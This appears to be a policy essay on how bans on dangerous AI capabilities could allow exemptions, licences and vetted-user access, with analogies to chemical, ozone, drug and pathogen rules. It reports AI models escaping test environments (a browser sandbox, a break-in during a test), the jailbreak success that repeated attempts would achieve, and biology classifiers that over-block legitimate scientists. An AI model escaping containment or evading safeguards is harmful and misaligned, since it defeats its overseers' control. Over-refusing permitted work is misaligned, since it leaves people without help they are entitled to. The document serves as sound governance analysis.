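Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans practices rather than capabilities. One ban, in force since February 2025, covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except systems intended for "medical or safety reasons". The same software is lawful in a clinic whose patients are neither employees nor students, if it meets the Act's other rules. The ban also doesn't cover detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue, so a haulage company can use AI to detect that a driver is falling asleep without relying on the exception.

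The European Commission interpreted the exception narrowly in guidelines issued the same month. Medical use means therapeutic use, for instance through a certified medical device. An employer cannot rely on the exception to monitor general stress or detect burnout. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. An employer decides for itself whether it qualifies, and a national regulator may check later. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

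The Act also excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The company's biomedical agent would probably lose the "sole purpose" exclusion once the company sold it to hospitals for treating patients.

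A 2026 amendment added bans to Article 5 on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December. A medical exception would be of little use here, because consent separates lawful intimate images of adults from banned ones, and no beneficial purpose justifies producing child sexual abuse material. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed exempting systems with effective safeguards against making intimate images. Such an exemption depends on what users can get a system to do, so it is closer to a capability rule than the rest of Article 5 is.

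A purpose is easier to exempt from a ban on a practice than from a ban on a capability. The EU ban on emotion recognition is aimed at employers and schools reading people's feelings, and that harm is mostly absent when a therapist really is using it to treat a patient. But a thief can still steal an agent from hospitals that really are using it to design an antitoxin. The research exclusion would be especially dangerous in a capability ban, because a system that might escape human control can do so in the laboratory, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

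### Why some exemptions hold

The exemptions differ in how they test a purpose, whether they cap the amount, and who can check.

| Exemption | Test of purpose | Ceiling | Outside check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Amounts must fit the declared need | 1 tonne per country | OPCW inspectors | No uncertainties in 2024 inspections |
| Riot control agents | Law enforcement | None | No routine inspections | Allegations of battlefield use |
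| Biological agents | A peaceful justification | No figure | None | A Soviet weapons programme under civilian cover |
| Scientific whaling | The permitting government's own view, until 2014 | Set by the same government | A committee that could only comment | More than 10,000 minke whales killed by 2014 |
| Emotion inference in the EU | Medical or safety reasons | None | National regulators, usually afterwards | Too recent to judge |

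Five cases are too few to prove which feature matters most. States may also respect the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals because modern armies have little use for nerve gas. Still, a plausible common cause of the abuses is that no outsider could both compare the claimed purpose with the claimant's actual activities and stop those activities.

An objective test lets an inspector compare the stated purpose with the actual work. "For medicine" is too vague, since almost any experiment on a toxin might help medicine one day. "To produce an antitoxin against this strain, for these hospitals" implies a particular kind and amount of work. A ceiling on quantity limits the damage if the inspector is deceived, and it makes deception harder, because a laboratory that asks for ten kilograms when its experiments need ten grams has to explain the difference. Without outside inspection, the claimant applies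 the test to itself, as Japan did.

### A ceiling for software

Quantity is a good measure of danger for sarin because a larger attack needs more of it, and because removing sarin from a storeroom reduces the amount left there. Neither is true of AI models. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, and that copy can be used to make any number of others. In this respect, AI models are more like bacteria than nerve agents, and the Biological Weapons Convention sets no numerical limit that AI rules could adopt.

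The caps on training computation in MIRI's draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill are a kind of quantity ceiling, but they limit how a model is made, not how it is used. A legislature could instead cap the number of chips used to run a model, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. This would restrain a very large model that needs a data centre, but it would be much less effective at restraining a specialised protein model that runs on a single machine.

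A better substitute for the tonne may be a limit on how much data can leave the building. Suppose the agent has 100 billion parameters, about as many as the largest version of ESM3. At two bytes each, the weights take up 200 gigabytes. A protein of 300 amino acids, written with one letter for each, takes up 300 bytes. If the outside connection carries at most one megabyte a day, the company can send the hospitals about 3,300 candidate proteins daily, but a thief would need nearly 550 years to extract the weights through it. Compressing the weights would shorten that, but probably not enough to make the theft practical. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the environments that hold its model weights.

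The same limit protects a small model much less. A model with 100 million parameters would leak in 200 days, and the authority would have to cut the allowance to a tenth to extend that to five and a half years. Inspectors would also still need to visit the building, because no such limit would stop an employee from carrying the model out on a hard drive.

A data limit guards against theft of the model, but a malicious user doesn't need to steal it. The design of one deadly toxin fits into the same 300 bytes as the design of an antidote, so no useful allowance is small enough to be safe. The exemption could also restrict types, as the chemical treaty does, and cover only proteins that bind to a named toxin. The company would have to check every design before sending it. Software alone might miss a disguised toxin, as the DNA suppliers' programs did in the study by Wittmann and colleagues.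 A limit on output is therefore still useful, because a biologist could examine 20 designs a day but not 3,300.

The hospitals would lose little from a low ceiling on designs. Their laboratory has to make and test each protein, and the Virtual Lab project produced only 92 nanobodies. If the laboratory can test 100 candidates a week, a request for 10,000 would be larger than the stated purpose can explain, like JARPA II's whale quota. An inspector could compare the company's log with the laboratory's records to find designs that nobody tested. This would reveal excessive requests, but not a design that someone had both tested and copied.

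The quantities that matter for an agent that might act on its own are how long it runs without human review, how many copies run at once, and what they can access. As a rough parallel, the chemical treaty prohibits a single small-scale facility from setting up its production lines for continuous operation. An exemption for the hospitals could require the agent to stop after each request. It would also have to require isolation from the internet, because a system that escapes is no longer subject to any ceiling.

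### An exemption for the hospitals

A legislature could now write a clause for the toxin outbreak that would allow one copy of the agent, on named and isolated machines, to design up to 100 proteins a week that bind to a toxin causing a declared outbreak. The designs would go to a single approved laboratory. The health ministry would declare the outbreak and the ban's authority would inspect the logs, so neither the company nor the hospitals would decide whether their own purpose qualified. The permission would end when the ministry declared the outbreak over.

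The clause must also avoid long notice periods. The hospitals' expected benefit of 1,200 lives depended on a ten-week lead over the lawful tools. A 30-day wait would cut the lead to about 5.7 weeks and the benefit to about 690 lives. A 180-day wait, like the one for new Schedule 1 facilities, would leave no benefit. The company would therefore have to declare its machines and submit to inspection before any outbreak. Once the ministry had declared an outbreak, notice at the time of use would be enough, as it is for small shipments of saxitoxin.

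The rule for the doctor with a dying patient could be even simpler, because her query returns only a dozen scores and no new design. An exemption could allow such queries without advance notice, much as the chemical treaty exempts laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year. The company would still have to confirm that she is a doctor and keep a record for the inspectors.

The strongest argument against the clause may be the risk of keeping the agent ready. If the company would otherwise delete the agent, storing it creates a risk of theft every year, but it saves lives only during an outbreak. If an outbreak like this one happens once in ten years, the expected benefit is 120 lives a year, and the break-even risk of an attack that kills a million people falls from 0.12 percent for the single use to 0.012 percent for each year of storage. The company might meet that standard by keeping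 the weights encrypted and offline, with the health ministry holding the key. If it cannot, the legislature should refuse the exemption even though the hospitals' purpose is genuine.

The clause also covers only the emergency its drafters anticipated. If the next outbreak is a virus that produces no toxin, the clause will not cover the hospitals, however many lives the agent could save. They could ask the legislature for an amendment, but the one for saxitoxin came two and a half years after the treaty took effect. Under an essential-use review, an authority decides whether a particular use is necessary and has no adequate substitute, so it could consider use against the virus without a change in the law.

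## Advance approval of individual uses

An essential-use review is one way to decide who gets a licence. Governments have licensed exceptions to bans on ozone-destroying chemicals, illegal drugs, risky virus research and pesticides that harm bees. Some of these exceptions shrank almost to nothing, but governments renewed others every year until they looked like ordinary permits.

### From application to revocation

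An applicant for a licence should state who will use what, where, how much and for how long. As with an exemption, the authority cannot check a purpose as vague as "medical research".

The authority then compares the application with written criteria. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, adopted an influential set in 1992 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision IV/25*). A use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. The user must also have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing stocks must be too small to meet the need.

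A government that wants an exemption must nominate the use at least nine months before the meeting that will decide on it (six months for halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers). An outside expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses the evidence and reports at least three months before the meeting. It recommends a quantity and a duration, and advises on how to make substitutes available sooner. The treaty's members then decide together, so no country approves its own request. Experts on the panel's committees declare their interests every year and promise to report any change within 30 days, according to forms the Ozone Secretariat publishes.

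If the authority approves the use, it sets conditions, such as a maximum quantity and a duty to report. The licence should also expire on a fixed date, so that the holder has to justify continuing the use instead of the authority having to justify stopping it. Renewal can require new evidence that no substitute has appeared. Decision IV/25 also requires the panel to consider which past approvals no longer qualify as "essential".

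Revocation ends a licence early because the holder broke a condition or the risk proved larger than the authority had thought. It works well for an AI model on a company's own servers, since the company can switch the model off, but not if the licence allowed the company to publish the model's weights. No licence for a barred system should therefore cover publication.

### Asthma inhalers

Inhalers benefited most from the essential-use test. They used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, to propel medicine into the lungs. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) estimated that the world used some 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in about 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each. When developed countries phased out CFC aerosols in 1996, patients had no CFC-free inhalers to switch to, according to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting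 CFCs* (2016).

The members approved 13,870 tonnes of CFCs for essential uses in 1996. By 2015 the figure was 258 tonnes, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* lists none for later years. Approvals stayed around 7,000 tonnes from 2001 to 2004, halved in 2005, and rose from 682 tonnes in 2009 to 2,488 in 2010. The rise was probably due to developing countries, where the ban took effect in 2010 and inhaler makers then needed exemptions too.

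The exemption for inhalers is a strong precedent for licensing because it kept patients supplied while manufacturers developed replacements. But inhalers were an easier case than the hospitals' agent, because any safe propellant could deliver the medicine. The agent's useful skill is also its dangerous one, so the hospitals can't simply replace the harmful part. They will stop needing a licence only if they can get the same antitoxin from tools with fewer dangerous abilities or through much better containment.

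### Methyl bromide and its two exemptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil and in shipped goods. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical" uses. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* sets a weaker test for these uses than the one for inhalers. The country that wants the gas decides whether losing it would cause "significant market disruption". The expert panel reviews the other criteria, including whether growers have feasible alternatives and whether the country is seriously trying to develop them.

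The exemption was very large at first. Governments submitted more than 140 nominations requesting 18,700 tonnes for 2005, and the treaty's members approved about 16,050 (Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, 2024). In August of that year, the US environmental regulator released a further 611 tonnes for critical uses (EPA, 2005). David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council complained that the United States had made no real distinction between critical and ordinary users. According to a report by the campaign group PANNA, he said that all American users had used 15 percent less in 2003 than the supposedly critical ones used in 2005. His organisation sued the EPA, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that the treaty members' later decisions were not enforceable in American law.

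Over the next two decades the critical-use exemption almost disappeared. Members had agreed that repeat applications should avoid increases, and the panel recommended less than a country asked for if it thought growers had alternatives. The last user was a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Its allowance stayed at about 5.3 tonnes a year from 2011 to 2020, which shows that a small exemption can last for years when one user has no easy substitute. It then fell to 2.85 tonnes for 2025. Canada promised not to apply again, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. In June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of the gas on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

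The same treaty exempts methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, such as fumigating timber before export, without requiring approval of each use. According to the Ozone Secretariat (2024), use under this exemption stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades, although alternatives could have replaced 30 to 40 percent of it. Countries still reported about 8,000 tonnes for 2024 (Ozone Secretariat, *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9*, 2026).

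| Year | CFCs approved for essential uses (tonnes) | Methyl bromide approved for critical uses (tonnes) | Methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3,321 | about 16,050 | about 10,000 |
| 2010 | 2,488 | 3,572 | about 10,000 |
| 2015 | 258 | 745 | about 10,000 |
| 2024 | 0 | 3.9 | about 8,000 |

The contrast between the last two columns is unusually good evidence for individual approval, because the gas, the treaty and the experts are the same in both. It isn't conclusive, because importing countries often require fumigation, which may leave exporters no choice. The decline in critical uses may also look steeper than it was, because some growers drew on old stocks. The panel thinks unreported stocks may still amount to about 1,000 tonnes.

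### Research on Schedule I drugs

A licensing scheme can also fail by obstructing the work it is meant to allow. The US ban on Schedule I drugs, under which courts rejected the medical-necessity plea in the cannabis cases, has an exception for approved research. Scientists who want to study a drug such as psilocybin need permission from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a clinical-grade supply, and suitable places to test and store it, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, reported that getting a DEA research licence takes three to 14 months and that a storage safe weighing less than 750 pounds must be fixed to the floor or a wall.

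The safe is a reasonable precaution against theft, but other requirements added less protection. Marijuana Moment reported that researchers told the National Institute on Drug Abuse that every team member needed a separate registration, and that the DEA sometimes wanted one for each building on the same campus. Some teams could not tell whether dissolving a cannabis extract in oil made them manufacturers, who need another, more expensive registration.

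The U.S. *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), usually called the HALT Fentanyl Act, addressed many of these complaints. It permanently placed a whole class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, a categorical rule, and made research easier on every drug in the schedule. Scientists can use its faster procedure if their project has federal health, defence or veterans' funding, or if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared their drug for human trials.

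These scientists send the DEA a notice naming the substance, the quantity and the proof that they qualify. Those who already hold a Schedule I or II research registration can start 30 days later, and BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026) confirms that they need no further DEA approval. The DEA has 45 days to register the others or begin proceedings to refuse them. A researcher may hold only the quantity in the notice, but can send another notice to ask for more. One registration can now cover several sites in the same city or county, a change from the old practice that Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) describes. A registered scientist who is already studying a drug when the government adds it to Schedule I can continue if she applies within 90 days and the attorney general does not move to refuse.

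If the DEA does not respond, a registered scientist's project is therefore treated as approved. Congress could accept this default because another agency has already reviewed the project and the quantities are small. It would be a bad default for a banned AI system that nobody else had reviewed. The more useful idea for AI is to check the person and the premises once, slowly, and then decide quickly on each project.

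A statutory deadline does not guarantee speed either. The attorney general missed the deadline for issuing rules to implement the reforms, according to Healing Maps' *Attorney General Misses Deadline to Streamline Research on Psychedelics*. Changing the ban itself can take much longer than granting a licence. Houck (2026) reported that the government began reconsidering marijuana's place in Schedule I in October 2022 and moved some medical products to Schedule III in April 2026. Research licences were the lawful route in the meantime.

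### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

American controls on risky virus research have alternated between broad suspensions and very light review. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread through the air between mammals. The head of a funding agency could make an exception if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and his agency had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

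In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review framework. A panel within the department would judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work securely. These are good criteria, but the panel could review only the projects that funding agencies referred to it, and they referred three in the first four years. Agencies were supposed to refer an experiment if it could be "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous pathogen. GAO later criticised this trigger because officials had no standard for interpreting it. A low number of approvals may therefore mean that most risky work never reached the reviewers.

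NIH also struggled to enforce its conditions. It let EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, study altered bat coronaviruses outside the pause. EcoHealth had to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had not promptly reported a result that called for review, which EcoHealth disputed. A progress report due in 2019 had arrived almost two years late, and the department's inspector general found that NIH had failed to follow up. When a condition relies on licence holders to report on themselves, someone has to check that the reports arrive.

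President Trump ordered a new suspension on 5 May 2025, the day before a broader review policy was due to take effect. His executive order covered federally funded research that could make an infectious agent or toxin more dangerous in any of several ways, a much wider class than the pandemic viruses covered in 2017. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report them to the White House science office. The journal *Science* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of studies by July. The order gave the science office 120 days to write a replacement policy, but the office missed the deadline. The suspension has no fixed end date and lasts at least until the policy is complete, so the status of these projects in late 2026 depends on whether the office has finished it.

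All these measures relied on federal funding, so they did not bind privately funded laboratories. An AI regulator would need to back its licences with a legal ban, because the leading developers do not need research grants.

### Emergency authorisations for banned pesticides

In 2018 the European Union banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. EU pesticide law lets a member state authorise a product for up to 120 days when a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". Governments used this clause to let farmers keep planting sugar-beet seeds coated with the banned chemicals. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 emergency authorisations for 14 banned substances between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids.

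The need was often real. Aphids spread a virus that cut the French beet harvest by more than a quarter in 2020. The European Food Safety Authority examined 17 authorisations for sugar beet in 2021 and found all of them justified, because farmers lacked good alternatives or because relying on the few remaining products might have made pests resistant. But aphids return every spring, and the law limited each authorisation to 120 days but not how often a government could grant one. The ministries that granted them also had to answer to their own farmers.

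Pesticide Action Network Europe and others brought a case against Belgium, and in January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the emergency clause could not authorise seed treatments that the EU had expressly prohibited. France dropped its plan to allow treated beet seeds that year. The court ended the practice without deciding whether each emergency was genuine. Drafters of an AI ban should state whether their emergency clause overrides the ban, because the same question is likely to arise.

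The United Kingdom, by then outside the EU, set a tighter condition in 2021, when it authorised a neonicotinoid for sugar beet only if a scientific forecast of virus infection reached 9 percent. The forecast was just below that, so farmers could not use the product. In each of the next three years the forecast passed the threshold and farmers used the product. The government refused the application for 2025. A forecast trigger ties an exception to a measurement the applicant doesn't control, but the exception can still recur if the problem does.

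### Why some exceptions shrank

The inhaler and critical-use exemptions shrank partly because chemists found substitutes, which no approval procedure can guarantee. European beet growers might have kept needing neonicotinoids under any procedure. But the procedures gave users very different incentives to look for substitutes. Methyl bromide users had to show that they had a research programme, and each year a panel of specialists could recommend a smaller amount. Beet growers, by contrast, could reasonably expect next year's authorisation to resemble this year's.

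Members of the Montreal Protocol could compare the total approved for each chemical with the previous year's. In the EU, each ministry considered only its own country's crops, and no one set a limit for the Union as a whole. The total matters especially for AI, because every additional site and user is another opportunity for theft. An authority should therefore publish a yearly ceiling on the licences it will grant and explain any increase. The ceiling may have to rise when a ban reaches new applicants, as it did for CFCs in 2010.

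### A licence for the hospitals' agent

An AI authority could divide its review into two stages. Before any outbreak, it would spend several months inspecting the company's building, staff and controls, and would test the agent on toxins that already have antidotes. Once an outbreak began, it would check only the new facts: the toxin, the need, the hospitals and the amount of use. A public-health ministry could confirm most of these in days.

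The second stage has to be fast, because each week of review means losing 120 of the 1,200 lives that the hospitals expect to save. A three-day decision means losing about 50. That delay is justified if the review lowers the chance of an attack that kills a million people by at least one in 20,000. Checking the hospitals' identities and the limits on their accounts could plausibly lower it that much.

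The authority could use these criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence | Could an authority verify it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The need is serious | The health ministry's count of cases and antitoxin supplies | Yes |
| Lawful tools are not good enough | Both sets of tools design binders for the same known toxins, and a laboratory measures the results without knowing which is which | Mostly, but a new toxin may behave differently |
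| The users are genuine | Hospital registration, staff records, and a call to a known number | Yes |
| The agent cannot reach the internet | Inspection of the machines and their cabling | Yes, while inspectors have access |
| Thieves cannot take the weights | Security audit and attempted break-ins | Partly, since a failed break-in does not prove that a foreign state would also fail |
| The agent returns only antitoxins | Screening software and a biologist's review of each design | Partly, because a disguised toxin may pass |
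| The agent will keep to its task during long runs | Behavioural tests and records of past use | No, because good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it |
| The added risk of catastrophe is below a set figure | A calculation from all of the above | No, if the figure is as low as one in a million |

The authority should replace the last two criteria with two conditions it can check: the agent stops after each request, and it has no internet access. If the agent can't do useful work under those restrictions, the authority should refuse the licence.

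The licence could keep the exemption's limits of one copy, one laboratory and 100 designs a week, but expire after ten weeks, because lawful tools should have produced an antitoxin by then. A hospital would have to reapply for more time and report the results from the lawful tools. The official with the key to the encrypted weights could unlock them for one session at a time, so the authority could revoke the licence by withholding the key. The official would not unlock the next session if the company failed to deliver its weekly log, which would prevent a long silence like the one in the EcoHealth case.

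The Montreal Protocol's duty to develop substitutes is harder to copy. The company could share its laboratory results with the developers of lawful protein tools, who might then improve their tools enough to match the agent. But data that help a tool neutralise toxins may also help someone design them, so the authority would have to decide which results were safe to share.

Finding independent outside reviewers would also be difficult, because many of the people who understand frontier AI models work for the developers, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them. Annual declarations of interest help, but an AI authority would probably also need well-paid permanent staff with enough computing power to run the tests themselves.

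### Approval in an emergency

The Montreal Protocol allows some emergency use before full review. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country only has to notify the treaty's secretariat to use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency. The expert panel assesses the use afterwards, and the members can change the limit. The allowance is generous, at about seven times Canada's last yearly exemption, but the harm from one such use is small and gradual. One misuse of the hospitals' agent could cause large and sudden damage.

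A rule for asthma inhalers is a better model. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/20* lets the secretariat, after consulting the panel, approve an emergency transfer of CFC allowances between countries, up to a level the members have already authorised. Patients can get their medicine quickly without an increase in the total allowance. An AI authority could similarly let one hospital use another's unused allowance of designs, on the same machine and under the same controls.

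Urgency tends to weaken review. During an outbreak, officials see the number of deaths every morning, but nobody can show them the attack that a careful inspection prevented. They will be tempted to waive whatever takes longest, which is usually the examination of security and containment. The two-stage system reduces that temptation by completing the examination before the emergency. If the company had never passed the first stage, the authority should not give it an emergency licence, even though some patients might die who could have been saved.

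Emergency licences would also need a limit on repeat use. The authority could grant one for 14 days and require full review before granting a second for the same disease. An independent panel would examine every emergency approval within a month and publish its findings, including whether the emergency was foreseeable. If the same toxin caused an outbreak every winter, hospitals would have to apply for full review before winter began.

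A doctor whose patient will die within hours can't wait even three days. When a doctor wants to give one patient an unapproved drug in an emergency, an FDA official can authorise the treatment by telephone, and the doctor sends the paperwork within 15 working days. An AI authority could keep an officer on duty for similar calls, and the company would unlock the agent for a single query. But if 500 hospitals each made one request a week, officials would face 26,000 calls a year and would soon be checking little more than whether the caller was a doctor.

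## Access for vetted users only

An authority could avoid most of those calls by checking each doctor once and letting software screen her queries afterwards. With such vetted-user access, everyone else can still use the model, but without its dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI ran schemes of this kind in 2026, although no capability ban required them to.

Whether a ban leaves room for vetted access depends on what the authority designates. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched in June, as "two configurations" of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later version. If a designation covers the trained model, it bars both products, because they share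 the same weights. If it covers a product together with its safeguards, Fable 5 can stay on sale and only Mythos 5 needs an exception. The second approach preserves more of the benefit, but a software update could turn a lawful product into a barred one. The authority would therefore have to test the safeguards as well as the model, and retest them after each change.

### Checks, classifiers and logs

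OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* shows what vetting can involve. An organisation must prove its identity, and the person who applies must have authority to act for it. The research must fit the institution's mission, as work on antitoxins would for a hospital but not for a property company. OpenAI accepts many purposes, from vaccine development to supervised teaching, but the customer may do only the work in its approved application. The customer must also have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. If it suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

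Approval loosens but does not remove the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model produces. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks output associated with weapons. Anthropic sets a similar limit for cybersecurity in *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Defenders can apply for permission to exploit vulnerabilities so they can test their own systems, but the ordinary application does not cover ransomware development.

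When a classifier detects a forbidden request, the company can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, known as a fallback. With a fallback, a harmless user gets a less expert answer instead of none. This protects the public only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or has its own safeguards, and the gap in ability between the two models can be small. On Anthropic's test of designing new protein binders, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent, while Opus 5.5, a generally available model, scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off.

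Anthropic also keeps logs, because a series of requests can reveal a plan that no single request does. It normally stores Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some hospitals could not accept this for patient records, and Anthropic is developing an alternative that keeps both the data and the automated monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure.

If the logs raise suspicion, the company can close or restrict the account. Anthropic has moved some suspicious users to older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, as Leong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. These measures are quicker than revoking a licence because no official has to act, but they give the user less protection against a mistake.

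### Anthropic's biology controls

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system sent it to Opus 5, which was less capable in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. Anthropic's assessments had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere. Precise classifiers would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and the company preferred to release the model with crude ones so that people in other fields could use it meanwhile.

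The restriction hindered anyone with a question about biology, including patients who wanted help with a laboratory result. AI researchers objected soon after the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, which noted that Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules for what content is permitted, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic reported that in its own tests the change cut biology fallbacks, in which blocked queries go to Opus 5, by about 85 percent. That figure measures the fall in blocked requests, not how often the classifier is wrong. If nearly every biology query went to Opus 5 before the change, about 15 percent still would.

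Patients, students and clinicians gained most. Fable 5 still handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The 85 percent improvement helped researchers little because Anthropic had only narrowed its safety margin, the almost certainly harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It still blocked dual-use requests deliberately, so when the classifier turned away a toxicologist, Anthropic did not count the refusal as an error.

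A better classifier can't solve this problem by itself. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner could have asked for the same steps in the same words. To tell a scientist from a poisoner, the company needs information about who is asking.

Anthropic says it let some users of earlier models bypass the biology classifiers after staff had examined their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with company policies. For newer models it created the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which life-science professionals can apply to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Mythos 5.2 goes to vetted organisations, so scientists can get the strongest model only through an institution. Permitted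 work probably includes at least some of the dual-use research that Fable 5 blocks, because Anthropic had promised to allow such research for vetted users.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it had designed the biology access programme with the US government but had not yet opened enrolment, which it expected to do "soon", according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. By then, scientists other than a few partners had gone almost three months without the new model's full abilities in biology. A wait that long after the start of an outbreak would use up the hospitals' ten-week lead.

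### Why most blocked queries are harmless

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly benign queries if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose users send a million biology queries, of which ten are harmful. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 5 percent blocks about 50,000 benign queries. If it also catches nine of the ten harmful ones, about one in 5,600 blocked queries is harmful. At five minutes each, staff would need more than 4,000 hours to review the blocked queries.

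Those errors can also fall very unevenly. Suppose professional scientists send 40,000 of the million queries and the classifier blocks all of them, along with about 10,000 of the public's 960,000. The average is still 5 percent, but the public hardly notices the classifier while the scientists can't use the model at all.

Suppose the company vets the scientists who send 30,000 of the professional queries. It gives them a less strict classifier that blocks one benign query in 1,000 but misses half of the harmful ones. One of the ten harmful queries comes from a vetted account, sent either by a scientist with bad intentions or by someone who stole her password.

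| Who gets which classifier | Benign queries blocked | Harmful queries answered, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Strict for everyone | About 50,000 | 1 |
| Light for everyone | About 1,000 | 5 |
| Light for vetted scientists, strict for everyone else | About 20,000 | 1.4 |

Compared with the strict classifier, vetting gives scientists about 30,000 more useful answers and lets through 0.4 more harmful ones, or one extra harmful answer for every 75,000 extra useful ones. Giving everyone the light classifier lets through about one for every 12,000, which is roughly six times the rate under vetting.

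These numbers are invented, and the advantage depends heavily on how many harmful queries come from vetted accounts. If three of the ten do, vetting lets through one more harmful answer for every 25,000 useful ones. Those answers may also be more dangerous than average, since a trained virologist with a laboratory can do more with them than an amateur.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the same approach to hacking. On 1 September 2026 it announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to meet that threshold:

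- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a person gives it only a general goal.

In one assessment, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. A capability ban with the same threshold would have barred Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and began releasing it on 3 September.

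OpenAI opened access to GPT-6 Astra in stages, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders.

| Users | When they get Astra | Cyber work open to them |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of trusted testers | First | Advanced work |
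| Approved defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier | After the testers | Advanced work for defence |
| Other organisations in Daybreak | From 3 September | Defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws |
| Paying ChatGPT customers and developers | In the days that followed | The same defensive tasks |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk | With other customers | Less, because the model refuses more requests |

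OpenAI already had evidence that its controls obstructed defenders. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. That month, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). It still expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted.

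The main evidence that the safeguards work comes from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, ten of them would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Separate classifiers should stop some of those attempts, and monitoring may allow the company to close the account before the attacker makes all ten.

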